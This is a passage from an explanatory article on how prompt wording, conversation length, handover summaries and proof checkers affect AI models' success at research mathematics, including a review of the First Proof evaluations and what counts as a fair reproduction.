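and conjectured that if all the numbers in the set are large, the score can be at most slightly more than 1. Jared Lichtman, now a mathematician at Stanford, had proved a related conjecture of Erdős in 2022 but got stuck on this one.

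A commenter in the online discussion *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, started by pr337h4m, posted the prompt Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro. Price told the model not to search the internet. He presented the task as a test of whether it could devise "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", and asked for a full proof or disproof. After the problem statement, he repeated that the argument might need creative and novel elements. The model worked for 80 minutes and 17 seconds.

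This is close to a bare statement. It doesn't reveal whether the conjecture is true or name a method, and Price, who didn't know the problem's history, had no method to name. The closest thing to a hint is the request for something novel, which may have been useful. Terence Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, and that they had made "a slight wrong turn at move one". The model instead used a formula that was familiar in related areas of mathematics but that nobody had applied to this problem.

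An expert's prompt might have suggested standard techniques and made a proof less likely. Hongxun Wu, an OpenAI researcher, described a similar effect on the OpenAI Podcast. He had sometimes broken a problem into smaller parts before giving it to a model, and found that this worked worse than asking the whole question because the parts reflected his own mistaken idea of how to solve it.

It is hard to tell how much the wording contributed to Price's success. He often tried Erdős problems on ChatGPT, so he probably had many failures too. The result also needed expert work. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and had to work out what the model meant before he and Tao wrote a shorter version.

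Several people in pr337h4m's discussion tried the prompt again. One reported a proof from GPT-5.5 Pro after 17 minutes, and another got an answer from a Pro model in 20 minutes but couldn't judge it. A third got an immediate reply with no visible reasoning, and a fourth had no success with the free version. Nobody in the discussion verified the new proofs. These anecdotes suggest that the wording alone was not enough, since the amount of work done on the same prompt varied greatly with the model and the subscription.

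### Do models give up on open problems?

One commenter thought banning web search was the key to Price's prompt, because the model might otherwise have learned that the problem was unsolved and concluded that it couldn't be done. Another pointed out that the model had been trained on the internet anyway. OpenAI's instruction not to answer that the cycle double cover conjecture is open was also meant to keep the model from giving up because the problem was unsolved. According to Scientific American, many mathematicians have seen models avoid looking for a new proof by citing earlier researchers' failures.

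The idea is plausible, since people behave this way too. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Thomas Bloom, one of the four who disproved the sum-product conjecture, told New Scientist that people try harder once they know something might be possible. The human writing used to train a model includes many texts in which the author says "this is an open problem" and then moves on to something else.

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) report the most systematic observations in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures, chosen at random from recent mathematics papers, in up to three passes. In the first pass, the model could search the web, and the prompt asked it to cite the results it used. It made a median of 40 search queries per conjecture. The researchers noticed that many replies concentrated on reviewing the literature and discussing the conjecture's status.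 For the later passes, they removed web search and told the models not to discuss what the literature said about that status.

| Pass | Model | Web search | Conjectures tried | Proposed solutions | Median output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 200 | 82 | 24,956 tokens |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | No | 118 | 26 | 34,522 tokens |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | No | 92 | 17 | 29,022 tokens |

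Output rose by 38% between the first two passes, as one would expect if searching had been replacing work on the problem. But the second model was also stronger, started with the first model's attempt, and worked only on conjectures that the first had failed to settle. Any of these differences could have made the replies longer. The solutions are also only proposals. When Jenne and colleagues had a new copy of the same model review them, 84% passed, and some of the counterexamples relied on careless wording in the conjecture.

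*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) doesn't fit well with the idea that models treat open problems as hopeless. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of solving each open problem in a set from geometric analysis. Its estimates were all between 50% and 99%, but it solved only 9 of the 87 problems in the main analysis. The model had prepared the list itself, so it may have picked problems that looked promising. A model may also stop early despite giving a high estimate. Still, this model's stated expectations were far too high, so pessimism can't fully explain its failures.

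Instead of calling the problem "open", Huang told GPT-5.5 Pro that the theorem "was recently proved" and that mathematicians accepted the result. The model succeeded in seven of eight trials, but Huang ran none without this assurance, and the model may have done just as well without it.

None of these studies gives a model the same problem with and without the word "open". To test this, one prompt could present the statement of Huang's theorem as an open problem, another could present it as a recent theorem, and a third could leave out its status, with web search off and the same budget for all three. Huang's theorem suits this test because the model had never seen a proof and would have no reason to doubt either description. Distinguishing a success rate of 20% from one of 40% would take about 80 runs of each version. Counting the reasoning tokens would also show whether the model stopped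 earlier when told the problem was open. Until someone runs such a test, "don't give up" is easy to add to a prompt, but there is no good estimate of how much it helps.

### How much does the exact wording matter?

Wording can affect answers even when it doesn't change the question. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) found that the phrasing of simple numerical comparisons could push models towards "more" or "less", although each comparison had a definite right answer. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) studied choices between a safe option and a gamble, with outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost. Letting the models read more information usually reduced the effect of the wording but seldom removed it. Newer reasoning models may be steadier. The study excluded reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had already found them largely insensitive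 to this difference in wording.

*Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026) tested more than 40 prompts on a task closer to mathematical proof, taken from an algebra competition. Each question gives two laws about an operation $\star$ that combines two elements of a set, and asks whether the first law implies the second. For example, $x\star y=y\star x$ doesn't imply $(x\star y)\star z=x\star(y\star z)$, because taking the average of two numbers obeys the first law but not the second. The model answers only true or false, so guessing gets about half of the questions right.

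The prompts ranged from the question alone to nearly 5,000 bytes of advice. The longest scored 54% on a 50-problem test, the lowest score of any prompt with advice. The table compares the two most thoroughly tested prompts with the bare question. All three were run with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the hard3 problem set. The official scores come from the competition's own benchmark.

| Prompt | Cázares's test, 400 problems | Official benchmark |
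|---|---|---|
| Question only | 59.75% | 56.3% |
| Table of counterexamples first | 71.8% | 65.3% |
| Quick check for "true" first | 79.25% | 55.5% |

The last prompt begins with a check for laws that can hold only in a one-element set, where every other law also holds. Cázares attributes its 7.5-point lead over the second prompt to the order of the instructions. But the last prompt is also 476 bytes longer, so order wasn't the only difference.

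The lead disappeared on the official benchmark, where the prompt scored 0.8 points below the official baseline for the bare question, so the advice made practically no difference. Cázares reports a gap of 4.3 points, but he uses the baseline from his own test. He attributes the lost lead to a different mix of problems. This may be right, but the prompt scored 90–95% when he ran 20 problems through the same provider as the official benchmark. A technical fault could also explain the result. In one of his early runs, a set-up mistake sent the model this prompt without the two laws filled in, and it scored 56%.

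Other competitors' prompts show more clearly that advice can fit one set of problems too closely. One prompt scored 99% on a set called hard2 and 56.3% on hard3. Another, named "hard3_overfitted" by its author, scored 81.3% on hard3 and 51% on hard2. Someone who keeps rewording a prompt until a model proves one theorem runs the same risk, because the final wording may be no better than the first draft for the next theorem.

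Advice that helps one model can harm another. gpt-oss-120b scored 64% with a 4,306-byte prompt, but Llama 3.3 70B answered "false" to every question with the same prompt. A 289-byte hint worked about equally well on both models, at 62% and 60%.

The largest effect Cázares found with an unchanged prompt came from the computing budget. Gemma 4 31B scored 50% with an output limit of 2,048 tokens and 85% with a limit of 8,192, though the second figure comes from only 20 problems. At the lower limit, the model ran out of tokens while searching for a counterexample and answered "true" every time. Anyone who tested the prompt only at that limit would have thought the advice was useless.

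## Does a long conversation help or hurt?

A long conversation leaves some useful text in the context window. Suppose a proof needs three lemmas, and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds 0.8% of the time, so it takes 125 attempts on average. If a verifier checks each lemma and the correct ones stay in the conversation, the average falls to 15 attempts, five per lemma, and each attempt covers only a third of the proof. A record of dead ends also helps if it stops the model from trying them again.

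A long conversation can also hurt. If a false lemma gets past the verifier, every later attempt that uses it will fail. The model may stick to an approach it guessed at early on. And after a hundred pages of failed arguments, the problem statement is a tiny part of what the model reads.

### One task in several messages

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much multi-turn conversation hurts models' performance on ordinary tasks. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and cut each one into pieces called shards. One school problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. The others separately add the snowball fight with his sister, his hourly rate, his target, and the melting. A model that answers before it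 receives the shard about melting will probably say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

Another model played the user and revealed at most one shard per message. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out, so the model could make several attempts. As a control, Laban and Hayashi also put all the shards into a single message as a list. Models' scores on the list were 95.1% of their scores with the original wording, so their poor results in conversation were not due to information lost in cutting up the instructions.

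The experiment covered 15 models, with ten runs of every task in each form. From the scores $S$ of the ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100, Laban and Hayashi calculated the average and two other quantities:

$$\text{aptitude}=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad \text{unreliability}=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude is the score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. If a model solves a right-or-wrong problem in six runs out of ten, its average is 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100, because a good run scores 100 and a bad run scores 0.

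When the shards arrived one at a time, average scores fell by 39%. On the school mathematics problems, the average for the 15 models fell from 87% to 60%. Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. So the models could usually still do the tasks in their best runs, but good runs became much less common. In a smaller test with two models, even splitting the instruction into two messages caused the problem. Setting the temperature to zero didn't prevent it.

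Premature answers seem to be part of the cause. In the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first proposed an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Some tasks may lead to both early answers and wrong ones, so answering early may not explain the whole difference. But in three of the four tasks where Laban and Hayashi measured length, answers grew longer with each new attempt, which suggests that the models were patching their old answers instead of starting again.

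These tasks consisted of short programs, database queries, calls to software tools, captions for tables, school arithmetic and summaries, and none was a research proof. A mathematician normally gives the whole theorem in the first message, so the model doesn't have to guess what the question is. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the drop occurs because the model misunderstands what the user wants, not because it loses ability. If they are right, a session that starts with a precise theorem should show a smaller drop. Laban and Hayashi also found no drop in translation, where a model can handle each new sentence separately. The same may be true of a proof that divides into independent lemmas.

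Another of their tests is closer to a proof session, because the model eventually has the complete problem in one message. After the last shard, the simulated user restated everything and the model tried once more. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All shards in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
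| One shard per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One shard per message, then everything restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Everything so far restated in each message | 61.8 | 65.3 |

In both the second and fourth rows, the model receives the complete list of shards in one message. In the fourth, the context also contains the earlier conversation, and GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. If the solved conversations stayed solved, restating the problem in the same conversation fixed about 43% of GPT-4o's failures. Sending the same list in a new conversation would have fixed at least 78% of them. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and to take the result to a new chat.

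### Have newer models solved the problem?

Newer models lose less accuracy, but the drop is still large. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, down from 39%. Some lost only 10–20% on Python programming tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model could look things up.

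*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the sharded tasks, including two from 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 13.7 points lower than when it received the complete task in one message, and Grok 4.5 scored 16.4 points lower. The small open-weight model Qwen3-14B had the largest drop, at 22.4 points. Grok had the best score with complete instructions but not the smallest drop, so a high single-prompt score doesn't guarantee a small drop when the task is split across messages. The tests limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, so they provide little evidence about models that reason at length.

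Li and colleagues then tested how much of the loss came from the models' own replies. They replayed almost 3,000 finished conversations, replaced every reply before the final one with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, which recovered about a seventh of the average loss. The rest remained, perhaps because the instructions were still scattered over many messages.

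The average effect is small, but individual effects are large in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, blanking the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these results would have changed in any rerun, so Li and colleagues also compared blanked and unchanged histories in 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. Blanking the replies raised the average score by 36 points more than regenerating the last answer with the history unchanged. But the researchers had selected these conversations, and the effect would probably be smaller in typical ones.

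Blanking the replies helped with calls to software tools but hurt in programming, where an earlier draft may be worth keeping. Replacing the replies with meaningless filler of about the same word count had almost the same effect as replacing them with the single word, so their content seems to have mattered more than their length. When Li and colleagues blanked one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, they found that 31.5% of the replies were harmful, 10.8% were useful, and the rest made no difference. A good summary would keep the useful replies, but the researchers could identify them only by rerunning the conversation without each one.

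The weakness may not be permanent. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond in a conversation as the same models do when given all the information at once. The trained models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance.

### Do models repeat their own mistakes?

Even a small, constant error rate makes a long task likely to fail. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked whether the error rate also rises during a conversation and, if so, whether earlier errors cause the rise.

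The task needs no insight. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Every message then names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

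To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A step counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Any drop in accuracy when all the earlier answers are right must come from the length of the conversation, and any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises must come from those errors.

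Length and earlier errors both reduced accuracy. Length affected larger models less, and the largest were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But even their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It makes sense for a program trained to continue text, because a page of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum. Asking the models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier history reduced it.

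These results were for models that answered without a long chain of thought. When Sinha and colleagues switched on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, the effect disappeared, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models that prove new theorems all reason at length too, but old errors may still matter for them. The Qwen3 models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. In a proof session, the model has to use its earlier lemmas, so it can't ignore a false one as easily. The two reasoning models that Laban and Hayashi tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others on tasks where the answer had to combine several messages.

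*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, likewise found that reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Turning reasoning on raised the scores of five model families by 7 to 14 points, but it helped least with the tendency to act too soon. Keeping the model's old replies helped it remember minor constraints in one type of task but made it stray from the task in another.

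Errors can also spread in real conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code that displayed data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that was right for the first method but wrong for the second. When its previous reply was removed from the context, it wrote correct code. Across many such conversations and four models, including GPT-5.2, replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary often led to responses at least as good as those based on the full transcript. Deleting the whole history made the responses much worse. These results are less firm than a count of correct answers because GPT-5 judged the quality, but they suggest that a short record can keep most of a conversation's useful content.

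### Retrying with a proof checker

A long conversation is more likely to help when the model can use a proof checker, because the model gets new information after each failure. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a simple scaffold and added its parts one by one to see what each contributed. They tested it on 100 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, stated in Lean.

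Each model the researchers compared proved only about 5% of the theorems within 20 independent attempts, and further attempts barely helped. The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.5 its last attempt with Lean's error messages and let it revise, which improved results more than any other part of the scaffold. A memory of earlier attempts helped second most, since a model that saw only its latest failure tended to repeat older ones. Tools for searching Lean's library and the web added a smaller gain.

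With a larger reasoning budget and up to 50 rounds of revision, the complete scaffold proved 54.7% of the full Putnam benchmark. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 5%, because the budget and the set of problems also changed, but the ablation on the 100 problems is strong evidence that revision with feedback works better than starting over in this setting.

Feedback is especially helpful for proofs written in Lean. A model can have the right argument and still fail because it misremembers the name of a library theorem. A fresh attempt may well repeat the mistake, but one message from Lean is enough to fix it. Bad references to library files caused 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors. Proofs in ordinary prose don't have such errors, and nothing automatically points to the faulty line, so they probably gain less from each round of a session.

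The most useful result for long conversations is that the model did better with short notes than with a full record of its recent attempts. In one version, the model was given its last five attempts in full, including the reasoning, code and error messages. In the other, it wrote short notes and updated them after every attempt. With notes it proved 7% more theorems at 20% lower cost, and the results varied half as much from run to run. Requena and colleagues had avoided keeping the complete history because it would fill the context and gradually make the model worse. Their agent is therefore closer to a series of fresh prompts, each with an updated summary, than to one long chat.

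Aria, a system for proving facts about software, keeps more of the conversation. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to prove all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library written for the proof checker Coq. When Coq rejects a proof, Aria sends back the line that failed, the error message and the goal still to prove. The model tries again in the same session, up to 30 times, with all its earlier attempts still in the conversation.

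Claude proved 79.2% of the lemmas on the first attempt. The other 884 needed about two and a half retries on average, and at most 28. Errors in the context therefore don't prevent success when each one comes with an exact correction. But continuing wasn't necessarily better than restarting, since a second independent attempt would also have proved some of the 884. Feedback also can't make up for a weak model. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 often failed all 30 retries on lemmas that Claude could prove, when the proofs were longer than about fifty lines.

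Aria also resets its sessions. One session handles at most six neighbouring lemmas, which often share definitions and methods, and every new file starts with an empty context. Kan and colleagues say that a longer history would dilute the relevant material and slow the model down. They describe six as a rule of thumb, so it should not be taken as a measured optimum. Aria loses little in a reset because the definitions and proved lemmas are in files that the new session can read, whereas a mathematician working in a chat window has to write that record by hand.

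### Handover documents

Diana Weinhold, an economist at the London School of Economics with no training in formal proof, kept such a record during two weeks of work in April 2026. *How a Non-Theorist and Two AIs Proved a Theorem* (Weinhold, 2026) describes how ChatGPT 5.4 Pro wrote most of the proofs and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them and explained them in economic terms. Weinhold carried messages between the two models forty to fifty times.

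The theorem concerns a buyer with a fixed budget who competes with a rival for the same goods. A conservation agency, for example, buys land that farmers also want. According to the theorem, when the rival's interest sets the prices, the buyer does better in large markets by ignoring cost and buying the most valuable items the budget allows. The standard textbook advice is instead to buy whatever offers the most value per dollar.

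After about a week, the main ChatGPT session began to repeat old formulations and propose approaches it had already abandoned. Weinhold opened a new session and gave it a handover document. Such documents listed the models' proven results, their failed attempts, the numerical constants they had established, and traps to avoid. The most detailed was several thousand words long and explained why each of ten approaches had failed. The new session completed the missing part of the proof in under an hour, using an approach the old session hadn't considered.

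Another new session, told to look for fatal flaws, later found that the proof from that hour used the wrong value for the moment when the rival's money runs out. The relevant rule of the game had been in every model's context from the beginning. Weinhold's models repaired the proof, and the new version was simpler. An independent mathematician then looked at the proofs and thought they were correct but inelegant.

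Weinhold believes that in long sessions the model comes to treat its early assumptions as facts and stops questioning them. Her case fits this explanation, but also fits others. A new session is another draw from the model's distribution of answers, so it might have succeeded by luck. The handover document may also explain the success, because it supplied proved results and ruled out ten approaches, which can greatly reduce the search.

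A second episode gives more support to starting with a clean context. Weinhold needed a rigorous numerical bound for an extension of the theorem, and four AI sessions had ended with the conclusion that only a human specialist could produce it. After advertising for a graduate student and getting no replies, she opened new sessions with ChatGPT and Claude and gave them only the statement to prove and a short program. The new ChatGPT session immediately found a way to replace a difficult two-variable calculation with one-variable integrals, and the two models together produced the bound. They had no record of the earlier failures, so a list of dead ends can't explain this success. That record may even have been the obstacle, since it included several statements that the task was too hard. But Weinhold also narrowed the task and told the models to act as specialists in numerical analysis, and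 either change could have helped.

### Separating a clean context from hints

When a mathematician abandons a session and succeeds with a well-written summary, both the context and the hints have changed. A test with four conditions could separate their effects. The tester makes many copies of a failed session. Half of the runs continue from these copies, and the other half start in new conversations. In each group, half of the runs receive hints.

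| | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Cluttered context | Failed session, then the theorem restated | Failed session, then the theorem restated with hints |
| Clean context | New conversation with the theorem only | New conversation with the theorem and hints |

The model, tools, computing budget and verifier have to be the same in all four conditions, and nobody should intervene after the last message. The hints should also be worded the same in both contexts.

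An invented example shows why all four are necessary. Suppose continuing the failed session works 2% of the time and a new conversation with hints works 32% of the time. At least three explanations fit these numbers:

| Condition | Only the clean context helps | Only the hints help | Both help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered, without hints | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Cluttered, with hints | 2% | 32% | 8% |
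| Clean, without hints | 32% | 2% | 4% |
| Clean, with hints | 32% | 32% | 32% |

Someone who restarts with a summary sees only the first and last rows, which are identical in all three columns. In the last column, a clean context doubles the success rate and hints quadruple it, but together they multiply it by 16 instead of 8. This would happen if the model could make full use of a hint only once its old approach was out of the context.

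The source of the hints affects what the test measures. If they come from the failed session, as in Weinhold's handover document, the cluttered context already contains them, so adding them again measures the benefit of picking out the important parts. If they come from a finished proof or a different session, they are new in both contexts, and the test measures the value of the information itself. A fifth condition, with an unrelated conversation of the same length before the theorem, would show whether the harm comes from the failed arguments or just from the amount of text.

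When Laban and Hayashi compared restated easy tasks without hints, GPT-4o scored 76.6 in the old conversation and 90.9 in a new one. There is much less evidence for new theorems. Lee's later prompt differed from Ryu's three evenings on Nesterov's method in having both a clean context and a hint, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

The theorem for such a test shouldn't be too hard, because low success rates take many runs to compare. Telling a rate of 2% from one of 4% takes more than 1,100 runs in each condition. The tester also needs several failed sessions, because any single one may contain an unusually misleading idea. A mathematician who is about to restart can still do a quick check by sending the bare theorem to a few new conversations before writing the summary. If one of them returns a correct proof, the hints weren't necessary.

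## What would count as a fair reproduction?

If the proof is already online, the model's developer has updated it, or the person writing the prompt has read the proof, then getting the proof again in a new conversation is only weak evidence that the model could have found it at the start of the original session. The table lists five faults that can make a reproduction look more impressive than it is, and gives a check for each.

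| Fault | What it can look like | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The published proof reached the model through web search or training | Discovery | Turn off web search and use a model trained before the proof existed |
| The tester used a newer model | The effect of a better prompt | Use the version from the original session |
| The prompt's author knew the answer | Success from a bare statement | Copy a statement that someone wrote before the proof existed |
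| The tester left out failed runs | Reliability | Fix the number of runs beforehand and report them all |
| Nobody fully checked the new proof | A correct proof | Use blind expert review or a proof checker |

Using the original version of the model removes the first two faults, except that the model could still find the proof through web search. The model can't have improved, and it can't have seen the proof in training because it was trained before the proof existed. Some chat services carry notes from a user's earlier conversations into new ones, so the tester should turn this feature off or use a new account.

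If a second model gives a different answer from the first, that is also evidence that it didn't copy. Xu and Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Discovery and Construction of a Counterexample*, studied ADMM, an optimisation method that divides the variables into blocks and updates one block at a time. Nobody knew whether the three-block version always converges when the third block enters the constraints in the simplest way. Under the researchers' guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol found an example in which the method never converges because it repeats a 66-step cycle forever. They gave the problem to another model, Kimi K3, without that example or any advice on how to find one, and it found an example with a 23-step cycle. Kimi K3 almost certainly didn't copy its answer, but the experiment can't show what GPT-5.6 Sol would have done without guidance.

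### First Proof

The main attempt to test AI on research mathematics under controlled conditions is First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a paper posing ten questions from their own research. They had a proof of about five pages or less for each question, but had never put the answers online or mentioned them in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form and revealed them about a week later. Until then, models could search the web freely without finding the solutions.

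In their own preliminary tests, the organisers gave a model one attempt at a question. They didn't reply to its answer or run the query again, although they expected better answers if they did. The best public models struggled with many of the questions. A one-attempt rule prevents testers from picking the best of several answers, but when a model fails, they can't tell whether it was unable to answer the question or just unlucky.

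A prompt can contain hints even when the answer is unpublished, because the people who write the questions know the solutions. The tenth question named the method by asking how a "preconditioned conjugate gradient" solver could speed up a certain calculation, while the fourth asked only whether an inequality is true.

The one-attempt rule didn't apply to the companies and members of the public who tried the questions that week. The organisers didn't enforce rules for them or grade their solutions. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and it could be hard to tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, estimated that AI had solved six to eight of the ten questions.

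One participant's record shows how much checking can change the number of questions counted as solved. In *A First Proof Sprint*, Corneli (2026) describes directing several copies of Claude and Codex, which drafted answers to all ten questions in under two hours. The project at first treated all ten as solved. After about 55 hours of criticism and repair, Corneli listed four as closed and fully validated by the project's own checks, two as closed but only partly validated, and four as partial or conditional.

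### OpenAI's simulated conversation

OpenAI tried all ten questions with an internal model that was still in training. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the researcher James R. Lee says that the model solved two problems at first and, in the team's estimation, at least three more as training continued. Later attempts therefore used a better model.

The staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After experts commented on some proofs, the staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They passed text between the model and ChatGPT for verification and formatting, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like". By 20 February, it thought five of its ten proofs were probably correct.

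OpenAI then added its appendix of prompts meant to simulate this manual work. *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, a blog post written as a conversation with Google's Gemini, quotes the appendix. OpenAI describes a program that uses the same steps for every problem, and writes, "we expect it produces results of roughly equivalent quality". But The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that OpenAI had tested the program on only one of the proofs.

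One success only weakly supports that expectation. A program that could reproduce only half of the five probable proofs would pass a test on one chosen at random half the time, and more often if OpenAI picked an easy one. OpenAI also tried the program after the deadline, when the organisers' solutions were already public, so the result could be contaminated if the model had web access.

The blog post also quotes a template with a blank for an approach the model should pursue. The prompt contains a hint if a person fills in the blank, but if another run of the model does, the program is a scaffold that replaces the person. A convincing test would run the program on all ten problems with one fixed version of the model, without web access, and count every failure.

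### Google DeepMind's second prompt

Google DeepMind's entry had less human involvement, but critics have disputed whether it was a single attempt. DeepMind used Aletheia, an agent built on its Gemini 3 Deep Think model. According to InfoQ (2026), one part of Aletheia proposes steps, a second looks for errors and a third revises. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they pasted in the ten questions unchanged and never replied to the agent.

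They then used a second prompt, which they had written in advance, to have Gemini 3 Deep Think act as a peer reviewer and label each candidate solution correct, wrong or fixable. If the model labeled a solution fixable, it also had to write a corrected version.

In the blog post, Gemini calls this a hidden round of self-correction that broke First Proof's one-shot rule. But that rule seems to come from the announcement of the project's second round, which the blogger had given Gemini. The organisers published that announcement in March, after DeepMind's February entry. "Self-correction" is a fair description, because the second prompt could change the mathematics as well as the formatting. However, DeepMind wrote the prompt beforehand and nobody reacted to the output, so the procedure fits the definition of a single-prompt run with a scaffold.

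According to DeepMind's own paper, the second prompt rejected one candidate, led to revisions of two and left the others unchanged. DeepMind had run two versions of Aletheia with different underlying models, and the paper gives the experts' verdicts on both:

| Question | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct, after revision | Misinterpreted the question |
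| 7 | Fatal flaw, after revision | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct according to five of seven experts |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No solution | No solution |

DeepMind claimed six solved problems. Only question 5 depends on a revised answer, so the second prompt accounts for at most one of the six. That prompt also led to the rejection of version B's attempt at question 3, which prevented a false claim.

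Choosing between the two versions contributed more. Version A solved four problems and version B five, if question 8 counts. Picking one version's answer at random for each question would give four and a half on average. To reach six, someone has to recognise the better answer on questions 5, 7 and 8, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge using their own expertise for this. People selected answers at both DeepMind and OpenAI, although InfoQ contrasted DeepMind's "strict zero-shot automation" with OpenAI's human selection. DeepMind published the results for both versions, so anyone can work out what the selection added. It also emailed its solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, to show that it hadn't copied theirs.

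Question 7 shows why an AI reviewer isn't a sufficient check. Version A's proof relied on the claim that a manifold, a kind of space, must have an even Euler characteristic if it has a symmetry that moves every point and returns it to its place when applied twice. The Euler characteristic is a number that summarises a space's shape. The usual justification requires the space to be finite in a suitable sense, which the proof hadn't established. Gemini had marked the solution fixable and rewritten it, but the flaw remained.

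*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a later test of whether an AI checker could find this error. The researchers first removed a second argument that depended on the flawed one and added an assumption that specialists usually leave unstated, because they expected the checker to object to something else otherwise. Someone who doesn't yet know where the error is can't give the checker this help.

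### The second round

For the second round, the organisers ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. The organisers asked contributors not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless the provider had agreed to keep no data. Before the tests, each contributor recorded the proof's strategy and how hard the problem had been.

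An entry had to be a program that used publicly available models, and it had 24 hours to answer all ten problems with no further interaction. The organisers called this "one shot", but the program could query its models any number of times. They ran each entry on a fresh computer under their control and kept logs.

About 30 experts graded the answers under random animal names. At least two experts assessed each answer and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. The organisers separated minor from major errors by asking whether the referee would trust a specialist to repair the proof without reviewing the correction.

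OpenAI and three academic groups took part:

| System | Main model | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Together, the systems passed seven of the ten problems. ChatGPT received the same short prompt for every problem, an instruction to work very hard and give a complete and rigorous proof. ChatGPT passed the same five problems as UCLA's scaffold, which cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil passed two problems that no other system did, one of them with an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. Since each system had one attempt per problem, those two successes could be due to ProofCouncil's scaffold or to luck.

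Technical failures complicated even this test. ProofCouncil gave no answer to Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers returned errors until its time ran out. The organisers obtained ChatGPT's answer to that problem in a separate retry, and the answer passed. Timeouts also corrupted several of Momus's queries. Testers should decide before the first run which failures justify a retry, since otherwise they can end up giving a system another try at a problem it simply failed to solve.

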